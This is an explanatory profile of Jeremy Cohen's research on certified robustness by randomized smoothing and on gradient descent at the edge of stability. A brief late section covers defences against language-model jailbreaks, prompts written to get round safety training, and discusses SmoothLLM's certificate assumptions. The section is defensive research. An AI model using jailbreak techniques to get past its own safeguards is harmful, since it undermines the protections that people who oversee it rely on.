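# Jeremy Cohen's research on certified robustness and neural network training

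## 2019: a robustness guarantee from random noise

Jeremy Cohen is a machine learning researcher who studies why neural networks behave as they do, both when someone tampers with their inputs and while they train. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Princeton and finished a PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 under Zico Kolter and Ameet Talwalkar. He joined the Flatiron Institute in New York as a Research Fellow in August 2024, according to his Simons Foundation staff profile, *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D*. ELLIIT's *Focus Period Lund 2026*, the programme of a research gathering in Sweden, still lists him there. He first became known for a 2019 paper on tampered inputs, and he began his work on training in 2021.

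### Adversarial perturbations and certified defences

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A neural network classifier passes the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. The arithmetic contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets them by computing the training loss, which measures how badly the scores fit a collection of labelled examples, and moving the weights in a direction that lowers it.

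An attacker can use the same procedure to change the image instead of the weights, so that the loss goes up. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Usually the change is so small that a person cannot tell the two images apart.

"Small" here refers to the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, its Euclidean length across all pixels. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could move one value across its whole range (255 steps in the usual 8-bit coding), 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

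By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences, most of which had worked against known attacks until somebody built a stronger attack. Adversarial training, which generates perturbed images during training and adds them to the training set, had held up better than the rest. But even for this method, researchers could report only that a particular attack had failed to find an adversarial example.

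For each input, a certified defence returns an answer and a region around the input, with a proof that no change within that region can alter the answer. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that it stays the same throughout the region. Researchers therefore score these defences by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a guarantee extending at least a stated distance from the input.

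Before 2019, nearly all such proofs worked by analysing the network itself. Exact methods used logical solvers or integer programming to determine whether a harmful perturbation existed within a given distance, but none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods bounded how much a perturbation could change each layer's output. They scaled to larger networks but sometimes failed to certify inputs that were safe, and nobody had made them work on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

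### The smoothed classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their method starts from an ordinary neural network f, the base classifier, and builds a second classifier g on top of it. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times over, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the class that f gives most often. In symbols,

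g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise is independent for each pixel value and has standard deviation σ, which the designer picks once and uses for all inputs. The classifier g is called the smoothed classifier.

Averaging over noise helps against a carefully chosen perturbation because an attacker who moves x by δ only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap by an amount that depends only on the length of δ relative to σ. This overlap limits how much the share of copies that f assigns to each class can change, however erratic f is from point to point. Cohen and his co-authors also suggest that the noise "drowns out" the attack because it is far larger. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on a 224 by 224 image has a length of about 194, while the perturbations at issue have lengths around 1.

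Cohen and his colleagues credit the idea to earlier work. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed smoothing as a provable defence, called PixelDP, and used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. They proved their guarantee using an inequality from differential privacy, the theory of how much a randomised computation can reveal about any one record in a database. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Both guarantees were loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the formula indicated.

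### The theorem and its proof

Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem guarantees that g returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm below

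R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. These bounds are needed because nobody can compute the probabilities exactly. The theorem applies to any classifier f, regardless of its architecture or training.

If we bound p_B by 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A at least 0.99, R is about 1.16. If f returns its most common class on only 80% of the noisy copies, R drops to 0.42. In the first case, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives about 0.28, so the better proof gives a guarantee about four times as large for the same network and noise.

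The two-class proof assumes only that f assigns class A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, with p_A above one half. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the copies come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ, and g still returns A as long as f assigns A to more than half of them. The assumption doesn't specify which points f assigns to A, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of those points.

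The worst arrangement fills the required share p_A with points that are common around x and rare around x + δ. These are the points z with the lowest ratio of the Gaussian density centered at x + δ to the one centered at x. The ratio equals exp(δᵀz/σ² + b), where b is a constant. It rises as z moves in the direction of δ and stays the same as z moves perpendicular to δ, so the points with the lowest ratios fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that the best way to tell which of two distributions produced a sample is to apply a threshold to the ratio of their densities.

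What remains is one-dimensional. For the region assigned to A to hold a share p_A of the Gaussian around x, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. The attacker's shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, and the share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-class theorem. With more classes, the proof treats the runner-up the same way. In the worst case, its region lies beyond a second flat boundary on the far side, and its share grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two shares equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

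### In what sense the bound is tight

Cohen and colleagues prove that their guarantee is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B, such as the linear classifier from the proof, makes g change its answer. Those two probabilities alone are therefore not enough to certify anything outside the ball of radius R. The result also explains why Gaussian smoothing suits the ℓ2 norm, since the set of perturbations it can rule out is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues guessed that other noise distributions would suit other norms, and later researchers pursued this idea with mixed results.

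A real network need not have an adversarial perturbation just beyond R. A linear two-class base classifier does, because smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and R equals the true distance to the boundary. For other base classifiers, the gap between R and the true distance can be arbitrarily large, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. In that example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. At the input 0, about 54% of noisy copies land outside the middle interval, so g returns class 1. Moving the input in either direction puts more copies outside, so g returns class 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change its answer. Yet the certified radius at 0 is just 0.1. The two class probabilities at 0 are not enough to prove that g is robust beyond that radius, so certifying a larger one for the same classifier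 requires more information about f.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, or determine with certainty which class g returns. The paper therefore gives two sampling algorithms, each with a failure probability α that the user sets.

PREDICT estimates g's answer by running f on n noisy copies of the input and counting how often each class appears. It then applies a binomial test at level α to the two largest counts. If the test cannot rule out that the two classes are equally likely, PREDICT abstains; otherwise it returns the leading class. The probability that it returns a class other than g's true answer is at most α. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but can make the two leading classes almost equally likely, so that PREDICT often abstains.

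CERTIFY produces the guarantee, in two stages:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the experiments) and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top one.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh copies (100,000), count how many fall in the guessed class, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. If not, abstain.

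The stages use separate samples because a class that ranked first by luck would seem more probable than it is if the same samples were used to estimate its probability. CERTIFY sets the runner-up's probability, p_B, to 1 minus the bound on p_A instead of estimating it separately. This makes little difference in practice, since the copies not classified as the top class tend to fall into one other class. With α = 0.001, the setting for nearly all the experiments, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false.

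The number of samples limits the radius that CERTIFY can return. Suppose f returns the same class for every input, so that g is robust at any distance. After n samples that all agree, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so the largest radius CERTIFY can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, that is about 3.8σ. This limit grows very slowly with more sampling. Reaching 4σ takes roughly 218,000 agreeing samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The practical way to certify larger radii is to use more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

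This requires f to recognise images under heavy noise. An ordinary network may not do so reliably, because the noisy images look nothing like its training data. Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ as the smoothed classifier. Training with a different noise level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much. Cohen's team suspected that a better training method existed, perhaps one that optimised certified accuracy directly.

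### What the method achieved

On ImageNet, the base classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. It took about three days to train on four graphics cards. Cohen and his coauthors trained one version for each of three noise levels and ran CERTIFY on 500 validation images. The table gives the best noise level for each radius. Standard accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images.

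| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The third row differs from the summary table in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which pairs radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57%. That pairing cannot be right, because the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.50 is about 1.9. The paper's appendix gives a certified accuracy at radius 2.0 of 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00.

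Random guessing on ImageNet would score 0.1%, and no certified defence other than smoothing had worked on full-resolution ImageNet, so 49% was a large step. The last column shows the trade-off, which is that a classifier with any guarantee at radius 3.0 gets fewer than half of untouched images right. The figures are also approximate, since with 500 images the sampling error on the 49% is about four points either way.

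Cohen and his coauthors argue that the certified radius can grow with image resolution, even though its formula does not contain the number of pixels, because larger images tolerate more noise. Given a smoothed classifier for small images, one can build a classifier for images of twice the width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels and doubling σ. The new classifier gives the same answers with twice the certified radius. The larger radius only keeps pace with resolution, because changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a perturbation twice as long on the larger image.

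Other certified defences could run on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, which allowed a direct comparison. The strongest competing method came from Eric Wong and colleagues, including Kolter, who trained networks together with a conservative certificate based on duality, a technique from optimization theory. Cohen and colleagues took three residual networks that Wong's group had released and searched for the largest radius that Wong's code would certify on each test image. A smoothed classifier built on a 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy at every radius. One built on the same small architecture as Wong's networks had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, a more telling result because it removes the advantage of size. Cohen and colleagues explain that training for Wong's certificate constrains a network so heavily that many of its weights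 go to zero, while the base classifier in smoothing can use its full capacity.

In Wong's favour, his guarantees are certain, whereas smoothing's hold with high probability, and his group had worked mainly on the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single pixel value), with ℓ2 as an extension. Smoothing also beat two other methods, one on CIFAR-10 and one on a dataset of house numbers, but its base classifier was larger than the rival networks in those tests.

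Certification was slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, the latter on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At 110 seconds each, the 50,000 images in the full ImageNet validation set would have taken about two months on a single card, which partly explains the sample of 500. Prediction without a certificate was much faster. With 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image, got 65% right and abstained on 12%. Using 10,000 copies cut abstentions to 1% but raised accuracy only to 69%, because g misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained. A user can therefore get g's predictions quickly and run the slower certification only where a guarantee matters.

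Cohen and colleagues attacked their own ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 to measure how far beyond the certified radius R a real smoothed classifier fails. For each image that it classified correctly with a certified radius, they searched for a perturbation that would change the answer, taking 20 steps in the direction that raised the loss averaged over 1,000 noisy copies. They succeeded on 17% of images when they allowed perturbations up to 1.5R, and on 53% when they allowed 2R. So for about half the images, the certified radius was within a factor of two of the distance at which the classifier fails. The other half may have been robust beyond 2R, or the attack may have been too weak to find perturbations that exist. It raised the average loss, which is not quite the same as making a wrong class the most common prediction, and the researchers did not set out to build the best attack on smoothing.

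## 2019 to 2026: stronger certificates and proven limits

The 2019 theorem works for any base classifier, so a better classifier yields a larger guarantee with no new mathematics. Most of the follow-up work has sought better classifiers. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 has risen from 49% in 2019 to a little over 70%. Over the same period, other researchers proved that comparable progress is impossible with smoothing against perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

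### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Cohen's group had trained the base classifier on noisy images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined this with adversarial training. For each training image, they searched for a nearby image that the smoothed classifier was likely to get wrong, then trained the base classifier on copies of that nearby image with Gaussian noise added and the correct label.

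Let F(z) be the probability that the network gives to the correct class at z. Cohen's attack looked for a perturbation δ that maximises E[−log F(x + δ + ε)], the average loss over noisy copies of the input. Salman and colleagues instead maximise −log E[F(x + δ + ε)], which averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. This follows the smoothed classifier's vote more closely. Because −log F has no upper limit, a few copies with F close to zero can dominate the average in Cohen's formula, even though each counts for only one vote.

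With the same ResNet-50 that Cohen's group used, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks only the base classifier, gave noticeably worse certificates. The guarantee is as strong as before because CERTIFY runs after training.

### Removing the noise first

Both methods require a network trained specially for noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman, Kolter and others, proposed placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Early results were poor, with 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

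Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They train on inputs of the form √α_t·x + √(1−α_t)·noise, where the timestep t sets the amount of noise. Smoothing instead produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. To match the two, Carlini and colleagues picked the timestep at which σ² = (1−α_t)/α_t and multiplied the noisy image by √α_t. They then ran the denoiser once and passed the result to the classifier, having trained neither model themselves.

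This certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 82.8%. Part of the gain surely comes from the classifier, a 305-million-parameter network pretrained on extra data that gets 88.6% on clean images. But extra data cannot explain all of it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini's group also tried a smaller network trained without outside images. After a little fine-tuning on denoised images, it certified 63.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 57.6% for Salman's method without extra data.

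It is less obvious why a diffusion model is so much better than a purpose-built denoiser, but training at other noise levels evidently helps. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately a fixed classifier recognised the cleaned images. At σ = 0.5, a denoiser trained only on that noise level gave 60.1% accuracy. One trained on three noise levels gave 68.1%, and one trained on the full range, as diffusion models normally are, gave 72.3%.

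Carlini's group also found that a single denoising pass beat the usual many-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step and fills in sharp details that were never in the photograph. One pass leaves a blurry image that the classifier usually still recognises. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did beat the single pass, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy. Under heavy noise, even one pass can produce an object of the wrong class. The group suspected that this explained their weaker results at large radii such as 3.0, where they certified 13.1% and Salman's method certified 20%.

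Later work has mostly tried to fix this. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tune the classifier on denoised images but discard those it no longer classifies correctly, reasoning that these images no longer show their original subject. This barely changed certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (71.9%) but raised it from 29.5% to 39.4% at radius 2.0. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead search for the noise that causes the denoiser's most damaging mistakes, then train the classifier on the resulting images. They report 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, which they call a new state of the art.

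That 74% comes from 100 test images, so its sampling error is about nine points either way, and it isn't clearly better than the 71.9% that Jang's group measured on 1,000 images. It is hard to say how much certified accuracy at this radius has improved since 2022.

The computation needed for certification has changed more clearly. Some diffusion methods denoise each noisy copy of an image repeatedly and take a vote. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, found that one of these methods took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image. Their own method trains one network to give matching internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, so that it can classify a noisy copy directly. Compared with Carlini's method, it raised certified accuracy by 5.3% on average and cut the computation needed for inference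 85-fold. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, using a local linear approximation of the network to calculate how the noise passes through it.

### The deterministic rival

The main competitor to smoothing uses a network's Lipschitz constant instead of noise. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. Suppose a two-class network outputs a number f(x) and chooses the class by its sign. An attacker must then move x by at least |f(x)|/K to change the answer, so this distance is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, explains that the certificate takes one run of the network. Smoothing has a Lipschitz property too. Salman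 and colleagues reproved the 2019 theorem by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ.

Finding a small K for a deep network is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually one too loose to be useful. Researchers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so every layer has constant 1 and so does the product. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which had limited these networks to modest sizes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced an update that needs less computation and keeps the matrices very nearly orthogonal, restoring exact orthogonality once per pass through the data. It also replaced convolutions, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels, with plain shifts of the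 image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their largest network has about two billion parameters.

It still trails smoothing by a wide margin on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii, certifying 41.2% of images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1.0. They give no figure for radius 0.5, but neither model can exceed 41.2% there, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows and the model trained for radius 1.0 classifies only 41.0% of clean images correctly. Cohen's ResNet-50 certified more than 41.2% at radius 0.5 in 2019.

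| Method | Certified at 0.5 (standard accuracy) | Certified at 1.0 (standard accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56% (65%) | 45% (55%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | 71.9% (81.1%) | 60.1% (77.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |
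| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | none reported | 22.4% (41.0%) |

Hu and colleagues criticize smoothing for the computation that certification requires, a problem it has never fully overcome. They also want an absolute guarantee, arguing that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses and that reducing this chance takes significantly more samples. But the number of samples grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks. When all the noisy copies agree, going from one in a thousand to one in a million takes exactly twice as many samples for the same radius.

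### Why smoothing fails for ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues had guessed that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and for some norms they were right. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Greg Yang and colleagues (2020) found that uniform noise works well for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that Yang and colleagues' method certifies 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ1 radius 1.0, compared with 33.2% and 38.8% for two earlier certificates based on Laplace noise.

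The guess fails for the ℓ∞ norm, which many attacks use. An ℓ2 guarantee implies only a tiny ℓ∞ guarantee. If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by t, the perturbation has ℓ2 length t√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/388, or about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an 8-bit image this is 0.33/255, a third of the smallest possible change to a pixel value. Brightening the whole image by one step gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.52, about three times the guaranteed radius.

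A different noise distribution would not remove the need for large noise when an attacker can change every pixel by up to t. Suppose a base classifier adds up all d pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Raising every value by t moves the total by td, while independent noise with standard deviation s on each pixel spreads the total by only s√d. Unless s is at least roughly t√d, the attack moves the total far outside the range that the noise would produce, and the answer can flip. Correlating the noise across pixels can make this total vary more, but the attacker can raise some pixels and lower others, and the classifier can add them up with matching signs. Averaged over all patterns of signs, the variance of this signed total is the sum of the pixels' noise variances, whatever their correlations. Some pattern therefore always has a spread of s√d or less, and the attacker can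 use it.

Three papers from 2020 proved limits of this kind. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise giving an ℓ∞ guarantee for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d on nearly every pixel. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Aounon Kumar and colleagues showed that for a broad family of noise drawn independently for each pixel, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√d, no better than the Gaussian rate. Yang's group proved a similar limit for every method that uses only the class probabilities under noise.

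Using Gaussian noise to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, a common test size on ImageNet, requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be about 1.6, and Cohen's classifier already got fewer than half of clean images right at σ = 1.0.

Higher resolution does not by itself weaken the certificate, because the certified ℓ2 radius can grow as fast as √d. The theorems also apply only to methods that treat the base classifier as a black box. A certificate that uses the network's weights may avoid these limits, but it would lose the generality that allowed smoothing to run on large networks.

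### Rounding, metrics and realistic threats

The 2019 proof assumes that the noise and the pixels are real numbers, but computers round them. After rounding, the noisy copies of two nearby images can fall on largely different sets of representable numbers. A classifier that reads the last digits could then tell the two sets of copies apart, although the proof relies on their overlap. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein (2023) constructed a classifier for which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at distance 0.8. There is no reason to think that an ordinary image network behaves this way by accident, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every classifier. Voráček and Hein's repair changes how the computer samples the noise, runs at essentially the same speed and gives matching certificates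 for standard networks. Rounding can also break deterministic certificates. One remedy is interval arithmetic, which carries bounds on the rounding error through the calculation.

Many papers report the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. Chenhao Sun and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that the field should drop this metric. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and gives the same answer on every noisy copy of an image. With 100,000 samples per image, its average certified radius is about 0.38σ, and σ can be made arbitrarily large. At σ = 2.1 it would score 0.80, which is higher than the 0.784 that Jang's method scores on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.

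The metric also rewards improvements on easy images. At σ = 1, raising the vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76 to the radius, while raising it from 50% to 70% adds only 0.52. Jang's ablation shows the effect at σ = 1, where the full method raises the average radius from 0.633 to 0.784 compared with plain fine-tuning but lowers standard accuracy from 54.4% to 48.1%. Sun's group suggests reporting the distribution of vote shares instead. Reporting certified accuracy at several fixed radii alongside standard accuracy also avoids most of the problem.

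The loss of standard accuracy has shrunk since 2019 but has not disappeared. Carlini's classifier labels 88.6% of unmodified images correctly on its own. The smoothed classifier built from it gets 82.8% right at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. With a good denoiser, certifying small radii lowers accuracy fairly little, but certifying large ones still lowers it a lot.

The more basic objection is that few real attackers limit themselves to changes within a small ℓ2 ball. *Position* (2025) states in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. A 50 by 50 pixel sticker that changes each value it covers by half the full range has an ℓ2 length of 43, far larger than any radius in the table. The certificate also does not cover most small rotations or shifts of the camera, which can change thousands of pixels at once. This is a fair criticism of anyone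 who reads "certified" as "secure". The best available reply is to apply the noise to whatever the attacker controls, which need not be pixels.

### Flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to training data in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Rosenfeld and Kolter had also co-authored the 2019 paper. The attacker can change labels in the training set, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail, and can choose different changes for each test input. The defence smooths the whole procedure of training a classifier and then predicting a label. Its output is the majority prediction that would result if each training label were flipped at random with probability q before training.

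For two classes, let p be the majority's share. The prediction is then guaranteed to survive any r flipped labels as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1−p)) / (2(1−2q) log(q/(1−q))).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this certifies four flips. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many for a given p, but takes more computation.

Retraining a neural network thousands of times for each prediction would be impractical, so Rosenfeld's group uses a linear classifier, fitted by least squares on features obtained without the labels under attack. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the training labels and predicts 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights depend on the features and not on the labels, so they need to be computed only once for each test input. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random variables, then limits the probability that random label flips move the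 sum across the threshold. Because the method draws no samples, its certificate has no failure probability.

Avoiding sampling saves time and also makes some certificates possible when q is small, because the formula then needs p to be extremely close to 1. For example, certifying 23 flips at q = 0.0001 requires 1 − p to be below about 10^−184, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

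The most striking experiment used those settings on 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Against an undefended classifier, an attack flipping at most 23 training labels changed the prediction on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10 it certified half the test images against 175 flips, and its certified accuracy stayed above chance up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the training set. The loss of ordinary accuracy was moderate where the features were good. At telling handwritten ones from sevens, the smoothed classifier reached 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The method's main weakness is its restriction to linear classifiers, because its results depend heavily on features that have to be learned separately.

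### Language models

Robustness is harder to certify for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no direct meaning for words, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Replacing symbols at random can certify a classifier against a limited number of substitutions, but a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, may be an entirely new text. The best-known attempt, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in the prompt, runs the model on several altered copies and aggregates the responses. Its guarantee, stated formally in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the adversarial part of the prompt stops working once k or more of its characters change, whereas the 2019 theorem needed no such assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic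 Guarantees* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM's assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with two kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper substitutes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and estimates the decay from data. The resulting certificate is more believable, but it holds only for attacks that behave like the ones measured.

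## 2021 to 2023: gradient descent at the edge of stability

Cohen next studied how neural networks train. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained ordinary networks with gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, and found that it usually operates under conditions where standard theory predicts it will diverge.

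### Curvature and the threshold 2/η

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights the opposite way:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the training loss and η is the learning rate. People usually train real networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Almost nobody uses the full-batch version in practice, but it is easier to study because it has no randomness.

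The gradient gives the slope of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how that slope changes as the weights change. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in one of these directions. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue.

To see why sharpness matters, take a loss with one weight, f(x) = ½ax². Its minimum is at 0 and its slope at x is ax, so one step moves x to x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x. If the curvature a exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum to a point farther away on the other side.

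With a = 20, the critical learning rate is 0.1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8, so ten steps shrink it to about 11% of its starting size. At η = 0.11, each step multiplies the error by −1.2, so ten steps grow it to about six times its starting size. A quadratic with many weights behaves this way along each eigenvector separately, so gradient descent diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds 2/η.

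A quadratic function approximates a network's loss well near any given point, so the standard advice is to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness.

### The 2021 experiments

Cohen and colleagues first trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They set η = 2/600, low enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout training, a pattern they named progressive sharpening.

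They then trained the same network at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, a little farther each time, just as on the quadratic. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. Then the loss spiked. On a quadratic it would have kept rising without limit, but here training entered a regime called the edge of stability. The sharpness stopped rising and hovered at 200 or just above, and the loss came back down and continued to fall over the long run, with frequent short increases.

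In another experiment, the researchers trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300, which showed that the higher learning rate had kept it from rising further. Something similar may happen in language models, whose developers usually lower the learning rate during training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tracked five language models and found that sharpness rose as they trained. Computing the Hessian's top eigenvalue was impractical for models of that size, so the paper used a proxy, the change in a model's predictions after random noise is added to its weights.

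The pattern held for eleven architectures on the 5,000 images, each with two loss functions, and for a Transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on Wikipedia text. It also held for three standard networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set. One of these was a VGG, an image network with many convolutional layers. To see how far the VGG's sharpness would rise without instability, Cohen's team approximated gradient flow, the smooth path gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. The sharpness climbed from about 6.3 to 2,227.6.

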